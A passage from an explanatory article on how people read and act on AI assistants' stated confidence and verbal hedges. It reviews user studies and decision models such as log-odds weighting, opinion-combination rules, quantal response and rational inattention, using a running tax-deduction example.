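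Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions, but the selection of questions may partly explain this. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of them correctly and PaLM 2 only 50%. Even people with accurate expectations based on everyday questions would have guessed too high. The selection is less likely to explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because that depends on how they ranked the answers and not on how much they trusted the models overall.

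In a second experiment, the models opened their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's estimates rose clearly with each step. Estimates also rose with length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, its short ones 34, and its bare statements, which gave only the phrase and the answer, 9. People were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they read more (0.54 for long explanations, 0.57 for bare statements), so extra length acted much like a rise in baseline trust.

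Steyvers and colleagues simulated assistants that hedge exactly when their internal confidence is low by keeping only the cases in which the phrase happened to fit the model's internal confidence. In these cases, perceived accuracy came closer to true accuracy and discrimination improved, but the participants' own answers did not. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a good one. When they departed from the model's answer in the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

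Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, did find that people made better decisions with hedged answers. Their 404 participants answered medical questions, some with responses from a fictional search engine built on a language model. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made participants less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and they got more of the questions right. The two studies suggest that a hedge improves decisions only if readers have something better to turn to. The translator does, since she can look up the rule or ask a tax adviser.

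Detail is a better reason than length to believe an answer. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied both the detail and the confidence of AI responses. The 304 participants rated, from 0 to 100, how likely a factual claim was to be true or how much they agreed with an opinion, then read an AI response and rated the claim or opinion again. Sparse responses gave one source and one fact, and detailed ones gave at least two of each, along with statistics. Each response was hedged, emphatic ("undoubtedly") or plain.

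Hedged responses moved people's beliefs 10.6 points towards the AI's position, emphatic ones 13.2 and plain ones 15.6. Plain responses also made people change sides more often than hedged ones did, while emphatic responses showed no such advantage. Wu and colleagues call the plain responses "medium confidence" and conclude that a moderately confident tone persuades best. That label describes the wording, but readers probably don't take a plain answer as moderate. Marvin's players relied on plain answers nearly as much as on confident ones, and the bilinguals relied on them even more. A simpler reading of all three studies is that a plain statement already sounds confident, so adding "undoubtedly" gains little and may irritate some readers.

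More detail also moved beliefs further and made people more likely to change sides. It is unknown whether the detail misled anyone, because the AI was always right in the factual task, so people who followed it did well regardless of what had persuaded them. In about 10% of cases, participants misidentified which side the AI was on.

### Giving a phrase a number

Models of how people respond to numerical confidence can be applied to a phrase once it has a numerical equivalent. The most direct way to find one is to show the phrase to many readers, ask each for the probability that the answer is right, and take the median. Readers should see whole sentences, since the same word can convey different levels of confidence in different contexts. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) takes this approach, using a language model to write 50 versions of an answer, ranging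 from high confidence to a refusal to reply, which people then annotate.

Equivalents can also come from choices, but this takes more assumptions. Suppose that readers' perceived accuracies for a phrase, in log-odds, are normally distributed around a mean m with a standard deviation of 1. Each reader relies on the answer if her perceived accuracy is above a threshold t. Then

$$\text{reliance} = \Phi\left(m - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}\right)$$

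where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for m and converting it back to a probability gives the perceived accuracy of the middle reader. The table does this for some of Marvin's phrases under two possible thresholds.

| Opening of the answer | Reliance | Perceived accuracy if t = 50% | Perceived accuracy if t = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% | 15% | 34% |
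| "Maybe it's" | 16% | 27% | 53% |
| "I think it's" | 44% | 46% | 72% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% | 61% | 83% |
| Plain answer | 86% | 75% | 90% |
| "It's definitely" | 96% | 85% | 95% |

The first trivia game set no payoffs, so nobody knows which threshold its players used. This matters for the translator, whose threshold is 75%. She will claim the deduction if she reads "It is likely that you can deduct it" as 83%, but not if she reads it as 61%. A reliance rate alone is not enough to predict which she will do, but an experiment that fixed the payoffs or asked for probabilities could be.

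The equivalents in the table are perceived accuracies, so they go directly into the decision. Passing them through the log-odds line would count the reader's distortion twice. To find the stated number that has the same effect as a phrase, one runs the line backwards:

$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{\ln\frac{v}{1-v} - b}{w}$$

With Li and Steyvers' average values (b = 0.60, w = 0.69), a reader who takes "I think" to mean 72% would react to it as they would to a stated 62%.

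Converting a phrase to a single number loses, among other things, the disagreement between readers. If the threshold for relying on the answer was 75%, the median reader, who took "I think" to mean 72%, should have declined. A model that uses only the median predicts that nobody relies on the answer, yet 44% of the players did. Predicting behaviour from numerical equivalents therefore requires the spread of readers' interpretations as well as the median.

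The number a phrase stands for also depends on its setting. Bilinguals relied on strong phrases 66% of the time in English, compared with 89% for Marvin's players, although the two tasks were almost the same. The phrases and the people differed, and a table of equivalents from one study would have predicted the other badly. When the AI states a number, b and w describe how far a reader departs from it. A phrase gives no number to compare against, so a low equivalent may mean that the reader is sceptical or just that the phrase is weak.

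The most useful part of a hedge may be the reason that comes with it. Suppose the assistant writes, "I think you can deduct it, but only if the course relates to your current work." If the translator saw only "72%" instead, she would leave the deduction out. With the full sentence, she knows what to check and might settle the matter in a minute by reading the course description.

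## How people weigh the AI's confidence against their own judgement

Suppose the translator remembers a colleague whose claim failed, and before asking the assistant she puts the chance that she can deduct the cost of the course at 40%. The assistant says 90%, which she reads as 89%. She now has two probabilities for the same answer, and whether she claims the deduction depends on how she combines them.

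### Four rules for combining two probabilities

Let v be the perceived accuracy of the AI's answer, as before, and let h be the probability the user would assign to that answer without the AI. If there are only two possible answers and the user favours the other one with 65% confidence, h is 35%. Let q be the combined probability.

Averaging takes the midpoint:

$$q = \frac{v+h}{2}$$

Naive Bayes multiplies the odds:

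$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{v}{1-v}\cdot\frac{h}{1-h}$$

This is the correct calculation if both answers were equally likely at the outset and the two opinions rest on separate evidence. Mean log-odds takes the midpoint on the log-odds scale instead. With L(x) for the log-odds of x,

$$L(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[L(v)+L(h)\right]$$

Discounted naive Bayes adds the log-odds and multiplies the sum by a factor γ:

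$$L(q) = \gamma\left[L(v)+L(h)\right]$$

This is naive Bayes when γ = 1 and mean log-odds when γ = 0.5. In *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, Wang, Lu and Yin (2022) took the first three rules from research on combining forecasts. They fitted these rules and an adjusted naive Bayes to people's loan decisions.

Suppose an AI says A with 80% confidence, and the user takes this at face value but favours B at 65%. The odds of A are 4 according to the AI and 0.54 according to the user. Naive Bayes multiplies these to get 2.15, which is a 68% probability of A. In log-odds, the two opinions are 1.39 and −0.62, which add up to 0.77. Halving this sum gives 0.38, or 59%, and multiplying the sum by 0.7 gives 0.54, or 63%. The last column of the table shows the results if the user favours A at 65% instead.

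| Rule | AI: A at 80%, user: B at 65% | AI: A at 80%, user: A at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 68% | 88% |
| Mean log-odds | 59% | 73% |
| Discounted, γ = 0.7 | 63% | 80% |

The rules differ most when the user and the AI agree. Under naive Bayes, agreement makes the user surer than either opinion alone would. Under averaging and mean log-odds, a user who agrees but is less confident than the AI ends up below the AI's 80%, which seems odd if she has any evidence of her own.

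When the AI and the user disagree, all four rules put A above 50% because the AI is more confident. If the user must choose between A and B and both mistakes are equally bad, each rule leads her to follow whoever is more confident. We can therefore infer little from her choices about which rule she uses, unless the noise in those choices varies with q. When the stakes are unequal, the rules can lead to different choices. The translator's threshold for claiming the deduction is 75%. If she combines the assistant's 89% with her own 40%, she declines under averaging (64.5%) and mean log-odds (70%), but claims the deduction under the discounted rule (76%) and naive Bayes (84%). If she replaces 89% with the assistant's true accuracy of 70%, even naive Bayes gives only 61%, so she should decline.

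### When both opinions rest on the same evidence

Suppose the translator got her opinion from an online tax guide that is right 80% of the time, and the assistant got its answer from the same guide. Both are 80% confident that she can deduct the course. Naive Bayes multiplies their odds of 4 to 1 and gives 94%, but the two opinions rest on a single piece of evidence that justifies only 80%. Averaging their log-odds gives 80%. Someone who reads a few websites and then asks a language model trained on similar pages may easily count the same evidence twice, because the second opinion feels like confirmation.

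Usually the evidence overlaps only in part. In a simple model, the user and the AI each receive an equally informative signal with normally distributed errors, and these errors have a correlation of ρ. The correct discount is then

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

The appropriate γ runs from 1 for separate evidence to 0.5 for identical evidence, and γ = 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. A user whose γ is below 1 is therefore not necessarily too cautious. To tell whether her γ is too low, a researcher has to know how often the same things mislead both her and the AI.

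### Inferring reliance when the user's own answer is hidden

Many assistants show their answer before the user has committed to one, so there is no record of what the user would have answered alone. A user who agrees with the AI may have changed her mind or may already have had the same answer. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) built a model to distinguish these cases.

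Sixty people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as chair, dog and truck. In each of four blocks, they labelled 48 images with an AI's suggestions on the screen and 16 without. The AI's confidence appeared as shading, with more probable categories shaded darker. Participants rated their own confidence as low, medium or high, and learned the right answer after every image. Each participant worked with one of three image classifiers. On average, one was less accurate than people, one was about as accurate, and one was more accurate.

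The model uses the unaided images to estimate how able each person is and how difficult each image is. From these it predicts θ, the probability that a given person would label a given image correctly without help:

$$\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} = s\,a - d$$

Here a is the person's ability, d is the image's difficulty, and s is how strongly ability matters for that image. The model then assumes that people form their own answer, keep it if the AI agrees, and otherwise switch to the AI's answer with probability α. When the AI is right, they end up right with probability

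$$\theta + (1-\theta)\,\alpha$$

Suppose a person would be right 60% of the time alone, and is right 80% of the time when shown a correct AI suggestion. Let α be the share of cases in which she takes the suggestion when she would otherwise have been wrong. Then 0.6 + 0.4α = 0.8, so α is 0.5. She agreed with the AI 80% of the time, but its advice changed her answer in only half of the cases where it could.

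People switched to the AI's answer more often when they were unsure of their own, when the AI was confident, and when the classifier was more accurate. The fitted model alone cannot establish the effect of people's own confidence, because Tejeda and colleagues required α to change in only one direction as that confidence rose. Their second experiment provides better evidence. In it, 75 other people answered before seeing the AI's answer, so their switching could be counted directly, and it followed the same pattern. Accuracy with help was also similar in the two experiments. For the three classifiers, it was 57%, 62% and 68% when suggestions appeared immediately, and 56%, 61% and 65% when they appeared after a first answer.

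Even the least accurate classifier improved people's results, which is possible because they could use its advice selectively. Tejeda and colleagues found that the average participant's way of taking advice did better than 97%, 87% and 92% of randomly generated ones for the three classifiers. This comparison somewhat overstates how well participants did, since a random policy may follow the AI most when it is least confident. The best possible policy would either always or never switch to the AI's answer at a given combination of the person's and the AI's confidence, but participants' rate of switching changed more gradually.

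Participants got quick feedback, which the translator lacks, and they could also judge their own confidence more easily. Most people can tell whether they recognise a chair, but someone with a vague memory of tax law is less able to tell how far to trust her 40%.

### How much weight people give the AI

When both judgements are recorded, researchers can estimate the weights directly. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) did this for people who don't know how the AI arrives at its advice (DGP stands for data-generating process). The researchers showed 160 photographs of faces to each of 377 people in the United States. For each face, participants set a slider to the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then move the slider again. The AI stated no confidence, and participants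 received no feedback.

The AI was right about 76% of the faces. Participants' estimates were on the correct side of 50% for 62% of the faces before the verdict and 66% after it, so most people would have done better copying the AI. In 79% of cases they did not move the slider, often because the verdict agreed with them.

The log-odds rules do not easily explain how much people changed their estimates. Under these rules, a fixed piece of evidence moves a belief near 50% the most and a belief near 0% or 100% hardly at all, but people did the reverse. Those who first gave a face at most a 10% chance of being over 21 started at 2.5% on average and rose to 32% when the AI's answer was "over". Those who started between 40% and 50% raised their estimates by only about 8 points.

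Kovach and colleagues compared several models of these changes. Their log-odds rule is a relative of discounted naive Bayes with separate weights for the two opinions:

$$L(q) = 0.14 + 0.78\,L(h) + 0.51\,E$$

Here h and q are the participant's estimates of the probability that the person is over 21, before and after seeing the AI's verdict. E is the evidence in the verdict, calculated from how often the AI gives that verdict for people over and under 21. E is 1.01 for "over" and −1.39 for "under". Participants give the AI about two-thirds as much weight as their own estimate.

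The contraction rule moves a belief a fixed share of the way to a target. After "over", people moved 30% of the way to 85%, and after "under", 23% of the way to 14%. Inertial updating leaves a belief alone if it is already on the AI's side of 50%, and otherwise moves it part of the way to 50%, with an estimated share of 56%. In a more flexible version, the data determine the targets, which come out at 68% and 41%, and the share is 41%. With these estimates, the models predict the following responses to "over":

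| Model | Weight on the AI | From 2.5% to | From 45% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds rule | 0.65 times own weight | 10% | 62% |
| Contraction | 30% | 27% | 57% |
| Inertial updating | 56% | 29% | 48% |
| Inertial, flexible targets | 41% | 29% | 54% |
| Participants' average | | 32% | about 53% |

The weights of 30%, 56% and 41% all describe the same behaviour. They differ because each is a share of the distance to a different target, so a claim that people give an AI "30% weight" means little unless it specifies the behavioural model used to calculate the weight.

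The log-odds rule captured 42% of the predictable variation, and the others captured over 90%. Participants who dragged the slider to zero may not have meant that they were certain, but the ranking stayed the same when Kovach and colleagues allowed for this. They estimate, however, that the log-odds rule describes about a third of participants better than the flexible inertial model does.

The AI in the experiment also gave only a verdict, without stating its confidence. If it had said "80%", both inertial updating and contraction with a constant weight would predict a weighted average of the 80% and the user's own estimate. The experiment therefore supports averaging over naive Bayes only indirectly.

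Under the flexible inertial model, participants gave the AI an average weight of 34%. The weight was 3.4 points higher for every 10 points of accuracy they attributed to the AI, and 2.8 points lower for every 10 points of confidence in their own estimates. Participants rated the AI's accuracy and their own confidence at the end, so some may have judged the AI accurate because they had followed it. Half of them had learned beforehand that the AI's accuracy was 76%, but this made no clear difference to the weight. Perhaps they learned too little that was new from this. They later put the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% among those who hadn't been given the figure.

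People also move only part of the way towards AI advice when there is no right answer. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products. Each then saw either a cautious or an aggressive portfolio, generated by OpenAI models current in spring 2024, and could revise their own. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. A short explanation of the recommendation had no detectable effect.

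Nineteen per cent of participants changed nothing and most of the others moved about halfway, so the 37% average does not describe a typical participant. The age experiment also had many unchanged estimates and some large changes. This variation, like the variation in how people read a phrase, matters when a decision has a threshold. If the translator moves halfway from 40% towards 89%, she still declines the deduction, whereas a neighbour who adopts the assistant's figure claims it.

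### Radiologists and shared evidence

Expert training doesn't necessarily make people better at combining opinions. Kovach and colleagues discuss an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), in which professional radiologists received an AI's probabilities for conditions such as pneumonia. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of their own information, although both came from the same X-ray.

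In the age experiment, participants' mistakes partly overlapped with the AI's. They agreed with the AI on 62.5% of the faces. Given how accurate each was, they would have agreed on about 56% if their mistakes had been unrelated. Presumably, some faces look older or younger than they are to both people and software.

A radiologist who counts shared evidence twice can make up for it by giving the AI less weight, but only when she and the AI agree. Suppose both are equally good and the correct weight for each opinion is γ = 0.7, but she gives her own opinion a weight of 1 and the AI's a weight of 0.5. If both are 80% confident that a patient has pneumonia, she arrives at 89%, close to the correct 87%. If the AI says 80% and she says 20%, the correct answer is 50%, but she arrives at 33%. Her errors therefore matter mainly when the AI disagrees with her, which is when its advice could have changed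 her decision.

The radiology data also do not settle which model is best. A log-odds rule that ignores the dependence fitted radiologists' judgements better than 11 alternatives, but those apparently did not include contraction or inertial updating. Kovach and colleagues re-analysed the data and found what they call suggestive evidence of the pattern from their own experiment. When the AI was fairly certain, radiologists changed their judgements most if it contradicted an extreme opinion they held.

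### Self-confidence that follows the AI's

All these rules assume that the AI can change the user's conclusion but not her confidence in her own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *As Confidence Aligns*. They asked 270 people in the United States to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, occupation and education. Participants answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and stated 80.4% confidence on average. In the middle stage, participants gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's, so the AI's answer to a question could not affect the confidence they reported for that question.

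The gap between participants' average self-confidence and the AI's average confidence narrowed by 0.42 standard deviations once the AI was involved. It widened slightly after the AI was removed, but was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Participants who learned after each question whether they had been right shifted less, and their gap in the last stage no longer differed significantly from the first. It made no detectable difference whether the AI advised participants, shared the decision with them or decided alone while they watched.

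Participants' confidence shifted towards the AI's but their accuracy did not change, so for many of them calibration got worse. Working alone, they were right only 64% of the time. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so any of them who moved towards the AI's confidence became more overconfident. When the AI acted as an adviser, participants with more poorly calibrated self-confidence missed more of its correct advice.

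The experiment is less conclusive about what caused participants' self-confidence to change. Every participant saw the same AI, and there was no control group that completed the middle stage without one. Most started out less confident than the AI, so practice alone might have raised their self-confidence towards the AI's. Li and colleagues point out that some confident participants became less confident, but high scores tend to fall somewhat on a second measurement anyway. Randomly assigning people to an AI that states 60% confidence or one that states 95% would be a stronger test.

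If the effect is real, an AI's high confidence can make users surer of their own answers, including those that contradict the AI, and so reduce its influence when they disagree. In the earlier example, the AI says A at 80% and the user favours B at 65%. Suppose that after a few weeks with this AI, her self-confidence has moved a third of the way towards 80%, to 70%. Under naive Bayes, her probability for A falls from 68% to 63%.

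A researcher who measured the user's self-confidence only at the beginning would wrongly conclude that the user discounts the evidence, because the discounted rule with γ = 0.7 and self-confidence fixed at 65% fits her final judgement of 63% almost perfectly. The user actually gives both opinions full weight, and only her self-confidence has changed. Cases where she and the AI agree can distinguish the two explanations. If both favour A, a user whose self-confidence has risen from 65% to 70% and who follows naive Bayes reaches 90%, whereas a user who still has 65% confidence and discounts by 0.7 reaches 80%.

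The simplest correction is to let self-confidence move. If s is the user's average confidence in her own answers and C is the average confidence that the AI states, then

$$s_{\text{new}} = s + \kappa\,(C - s)$$

where κ is the share of the gap that closes, a third in this example. Estimating κ requires repeated measurements of self-confidence, taken before the user sees each AI answer. The unaided images in the experiment by Tejeda and colleagues serve a similar purpose, because they come between the assisted ones and so record people's confidence after the AI has had a chance to change it.

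## Choosing to accept, decline or check: the quantal response model

After forming a belief about the answer, the translator has to decide what to do. Suppose she has no opinion of her own about the course, so her belief is her reading of the stated 90%, v = 0.89. (If she has an opinion, the combined probability replaces v in the formulas below.) At a loss ratio of 3, she expects to gain 0.57 by claiming the deduction and 0 by leaving it out. Claiming is therefore the better option, but people choose the better option only most of the time. Quantal response, also called logit choice, gives the probability that they do.

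### Where the formula comes from

Suppose people act on a noisy impression of each option's payoff. The translator perceives each payoff as its expected value plus an error, ε_A for accepting and ε_D for declining. The errors change from one occasion to the next, and she takes whichever option looks better. If Δ is the expected payoff of accepting minus that of declining, she accepts when ε_D is smaller than ε_A + Δ.

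Economists call this a random utility model. To get a probability from it, we need to know how the errors are distributed. The logit rule assumes that they are independent and follow the extreme value distribution, whose cumulative form is F(x) = exp(−e^(−λx)). A larger λ means smaller errors. With f as the density of F, and substituting t = e^(−λx), the probability of accepting is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \int f(x)\,F(x+\Delta)\,dx = \int_0^\infty e^{-t\left(1+e^{-\lambda\Delta}\right)}dt = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\Delta}}$$

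For the translator, Δ = (1+β)v − β, so

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\lambda\left[(1+\beta)v-\beta\right]\right)}$$

The precision λ measures how strongly her choices follow differences in expected payoff. At λ = 0 she accepts half the time whatever she believes, and as λ grows she comes closer to always taking the better option. The value of λ depends on the unit of payoff. One unit here is €100, so a λ of 2 would become 0.02 if we measured payoffs in euros.

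*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) traces the rule to Bradley and Terry, who proposed it for pairs of options in 1952, and to the psychologist Duncan Luce, who extended it to any number of options in 1959. Luce assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available, and showed, without assuming noisy payoffs, that choice probabilities must then have the logit form. In 1974, the economist Daniel McFadden proved that independent noise in the payoffs produces this form only if the noise follows the extreme value distribution. McKelvey and Palfrey applied the rule to games in 1995 to allow for randomness in how people play them in experiments.

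Neither foundation is very secure. Matějka and McKay note that there is no clear economic or psychological reason why the noise should follow this particular distribution. With two options, the choice of distribution hardly matters, because normally distributed noise gives almost the same curve. With three or more, Luce's assumption can lead to implausible predictions, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960. Suppose a tax program offers the translator the buttons "Claim", "Claim and continue" and "Leave out". At λ = 2, the rule predicts that she claims 76% of the time if there is one claim button and 86% if there are two, although both buttons do the same thing.

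### Why precision can make things worse

The table shows the rule's predictions for two users given 100 answers that the assistant states with 90% confidence, of which 70 are right. One user believes that 89% are right, as the translator does, and the other knows that 70% are.

| Precision | Accepts if she believes 89% | Average result | Accepts if she believes 70% | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
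| λ = 0.5 | 57% | −€1,140 | 48% | −€950 |
| λ = 2 | 76% | −€1,520 | 40% | −€800 |
| λ = 10 | 99.7% | −€1,990 | 12% | −€240 |

Precision helps a user only when her belief is right. The translator loses €20 on average on each answer she accepts, and the more consistently she acts on her mistaken belief, the more answers she accepts. A cleaner interface or a quieter office might reduce her random errors, but with this assistant it would also increase her losses. A designer can therefore count more consistent choices as an improvement only when the stated confidence is worth acting on.

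Noise alone can cost only so much. Logit probabilities are also the solution to an optimisation problem, in which a person chooses probabilities p₁ to pₙ for n options so as to maximise

$$\sum_i p_i U_i - \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i p_i \ln(n\,p_i)$$

where Uᵢ is the expected payoff of option i. The second sum is zero if she picks at random, and it reaches its maximum, ln(n), if she always picks the same option. Always picking the best option would therefore score U_max − ln(n)/λ. The logit probabilities score at least that much, and the penalty never adds to the score, so their expected payoff is at most ln(n)/λ below that of the best option.

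For two options and λ = 2, the bound is 0.35. By her own estimates, the translator loses 0.14 to noise, because she passes up an expected 0.57 on 24% of occasions. At λ = 10, the bound falls to 0.07 and the loss to 0.002. The bound applies only to payoffs as she estimates them. By those estimates, she gets almost all the available payoff at λ = 10, but she actually loses 0.2 per answer.

### Constant errors and habits

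Under a simpler rule, people choose the worse option at a fixed rate. If that rate is 10%, the translator would accept 90% of the answers she believes are 76% likely to be right, and also 90% of those she believes are 99% likely to be right. She would accept only 10% of those she puts at 74%, just below her threshold. Under the logit rule with λ = 2, she would accept 48% of answers at 74%, 52% at 76% and 87% at 99%, because mistakes become rarer as the expected loss from them grows.

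Stakes also affect the two rules differently. If every payoff became ten times larger, the logit user would choose as though her precision had risen tenfold, but the slip rate would stay at 10%. The slip rule is a reasonable model of pressing the wrong button, and the logit rule is a reasonable model of judging a close call. Real choices presumably involve both kinds of error.

Habit may also affect the user's choices. Suppose that she repeats her last choice with probability π and otherwise follows the logit rule. With π = 0.3 and a logit probability of accepting of 76%, she accepts 83% of the time after accepting and 53% of the time after declining. Her overall acceptance rate is still 76%, so a researcher could detect the habit only from the order of her choices.

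### A search through the models

Wang and colleagues tested all three rules in the same loan experiment they used to compare ways of combining opinions. The 404 participants each judged 40 loans. For each loan, they saw seven facts about the loan and the borrower, an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would default, and the AI's confidence. They then accepted or rejected the prediction. The AI's confidence was calibrated, and participants were told this in the instructions. They did not learn during the task whether their decisions were right. Participants earned 10 points for each right decision. For each wrong one, 214 of them lost 20 points (a loss ratio of 2) and the other 190 lost 5 points (a loss ratio of 0.5). At the end, 400 points were worth a dollar.

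Participants did not record their own predictions before accepting or rejecting, so the researchers estimated them. In a pilot study, 211 other people judged a separate set of loans without AI and stated their confidence. A neural network trained on their answers predicted what an average person would think of each loan in the main experiment. In tests on pilot loans, it predicted the average person's verdict correctly 78% of the time.

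Each candidate model paired a way of valuing the options with a rule for choosing between them. The basic models used only the AI's confidence, either at face value or through a weighting curve, and their choice rule was constant errors, logit, or logit plus habit. The richer models added the person's own opinion, which could either enter the belief through one of the four combination rules or change the choice directly, raising the odds of accepting when the person agreed with the AI and lowering them when she disagreed. The researchers fitted each model with one set of parameters for everyone at a given loss ratio, and scored it by how well it predicted people left out of the fit. They compared the models with logistic regression, which predicted acceptance directly from the loan's features and the AI's output, without modeling how people think.

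All the basic models did worse than logistic regression. Among the basic choice rules, the one with constant errors fitted best. The estimated habit of repeating the previous choice was zero, which is fairly strong evidence against such a habit. Differences between people should have produced a positive estimate even without one, because someone who accepts most predictions will often accept two in a row.

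Adding people's own opinions improved the fit considerably. The best model used them both to model the belief, through discounted naive Bayes, and to adjust the choice. Even with a pilot study to supply those opinions, it was only as accurate as logistic regression on average, though its accuracy varied less between test groups. The model does offer an interpretation of people's choices, but this is valid only if its parameters measure what they appear to measure.

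#### What the loss ratio did in this task

In the loan task, rejecting the AI's prediction meant making the opposite one, which could also be wrong and incur the penalty. Accepting yields (1+β)v − β on average, as before, but rejecting yields (1 − v) − βv instead of 0. The difference is

$$\left[(1+\beta)v-\beta\right]-\left[1-(1+\beta)v\right] = (1+\beta)(2v-1)$$

The payoff difference is zero at v = 0.5 whatever the value of β. A larger penalty therefore leaves the threshold at 50% but scales up the payoff difference, which makes choices sharper under the logit rule. At the same precision λ, raising the loss ratio β from 0.5 to 2 doubles the exponent, because 1 + β rises from 1.5 to 3.

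The translator's position is different because she can leave the deduction out and lose nothing. If she believes an answer is 65% likely to be right, then with a loss ratio of 3 and λ = 2 she accepts it 31% of the time. If declining meant betting on the opposite answer, she would accept it 92% of the time. A designer who applied a forced-choice model to a setting where users can abstain would therefore badly misjudge the effect of stakes.

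The 50% threshold also helps explain why constant errors fitted best among the basic rules. When an AI chooses between two answers, its confidence in the one it recommends is never below 50%. At face value, accepting was always the better option, so the constant-error rule predicted the same acceptance rate for every loan. The logit rule had to predict 50% acceptance whenever the AI's confidence was 50%. If people accepted far more than half of those recommendations, the logit rule would fit badly even if they did respond to confidence. Logistic regression may have done better partly because its intercept can absorb a general tendency to accept. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a default decision to the choice rule in future work.

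#### Do higher stakes change how people read confidence?

The best model's weighting curve is the log-odds line with b = 0, applied to the combined probability, so its single parameter corresponds to the confidence sensitivity w. The estimates were 1.99 at the low penalty and 0.63 at the high one. With these values, a combined probability of 70% becomes 84% at the low penalty and 63% at the high one. Wang and colleagues conclude that people believe less strongly that the AI is correct when more is at stake. They also find that people's own opinions matter more at the high penalty, where agreement with the AI raises acceptance more and disagreement lowers it more.

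Both patterns are plausible, but the estimates of w are weaker evidence for a change in belief than they seem. For probabilities near 50%, the logit rule depends almost entirely on the product of λ and w, so it is hard to distinguish a user who reads confidence cautiously and acts on it decisively from one who exaggerates it and acts erratically. The estimates varied little across the five rounds of fitting, but some agreement is expected because any two rounds shared three-quarters of their participants. Once a model included people's own opinions, neither the weighting curve nor the choice between logit and constant errors made a significant difference to its predictions. The experiment shows clearly that people's own opinions matter, but it remains fairly uncertain what form the randomness in their choices takes.

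### Limited attention

So far the noise has been a fact about the user that she cannot change. Rational inattention models instead treat it as the result of a decision about how much to find out. In the model of Matějka and McKay, a person starts with prior beliefs about the payoffs and can study them before choosing. She may learn anything she likes, but she pays in proportion to how much she reduces her uncertainty, roughly as if she were asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed price each. They prove that the best strategy leads to these choice probabilities:

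$$P_i = \frac{q_i\,e^{\lambda u_i}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{\lambda u_j}}$$

Here uᵢ is the actual payoff of option i, which the person doesn't know in advance, and λ is one divided by the cost of information. (Their paper uses λ for the cost itself.) The weight qᵢ is the share of all occasions on which she chooses option i, and it follows from her prior beliefs and the cost of information. If her prior beliefs give her no reason to favour any option, the weights are equal and the formula reduces to ordinary logit. The model also answers Debreu's objection, because a person who knows that two buttons do the same thing ignores one of them.

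Solving the model for the translator's two possible payoffs from accepting, 1 and −3, gives the following:

| | Believes 89%: accepts right answers | Believes 89%: accepts wrong answers | Believes 70%: accepts right answers | Believes 70%: accepts wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 49% | 16% |
| λ = 0.5 | 99% | 90% | 56% | 15% |
| λ = 2 | 98% | 2% | 93% | 0.5% |

In ordinary quantal response, the translator accepts right and wrong answers equally often if they come with the same stated confidence. In this model she can tell them apart, and how well she does so depends on how much effort attention takes. When it takes a lot of effort, her behavior stays consistent instead of becoming erratic. If λ is below about 0.46 and she believes each answer is 89% likely to be right, she accepts them all without looking.

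In the model, overconfidence harms the user a second way, because it removes her reason to check the answers as well as raising her estimate of each one. At λ = 0.5, a user who knows that 70% of the answers are right spots most of the wrong ones and gains about €2,600 over 100 answers, before counting her effort. A user who believes that 89% are right hardly checks and loses about €1,200.

Researchers may not be able to tell from choices alone which account is correct. According to *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020), rational inattention can produce the same choice probabilities as any random utility model with additive noise, provided the cost of information takes a suitable form and prior beliefs stay fixed. To distinguish the accounts, researchers therefore have to change people's prior beliefs or the options. In Matějka and McKay's model,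 adding an option can make people more likely to choose an existing one, which no random utility model allows.

#### A default in place of a prior

A simpler version of the formula keeps the expected payoff and treats q as a low-effort default, meaning what the user would do if she gave the matter no thought. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, derive it by replacing the equal weights in the optimisation problem with q, so that moving away from the default is what costs effort. For accepting and declining, it gives

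$$\ln\frac{P(\text{accept})}{P(\text{decline})} = \lambda\Delta + \ln\frac{q_{\text{accept}}}{q_{\text{decline}}}$$

Suppose the assistant states 70% confidence. The translator reads this as 77% and expects to gain 0.06 by accepting. At λ = 2 with no default, she accepts 53% of the time. If her default favours accepting by four to one, she accepts 82% of the time.

A researcher who left out the default would explain the 82% acceptance rate by concluding that the translator had read the 70% as 94%. Doubling all the payoffs would show which explanation was right, as long as the default stayed the same. A translator with the default would then accept 84% of the time, while one who had read the 70% as 94% would accept 95% of the time. The same test could show how much of the baseline trust b is only a habit of accepting.

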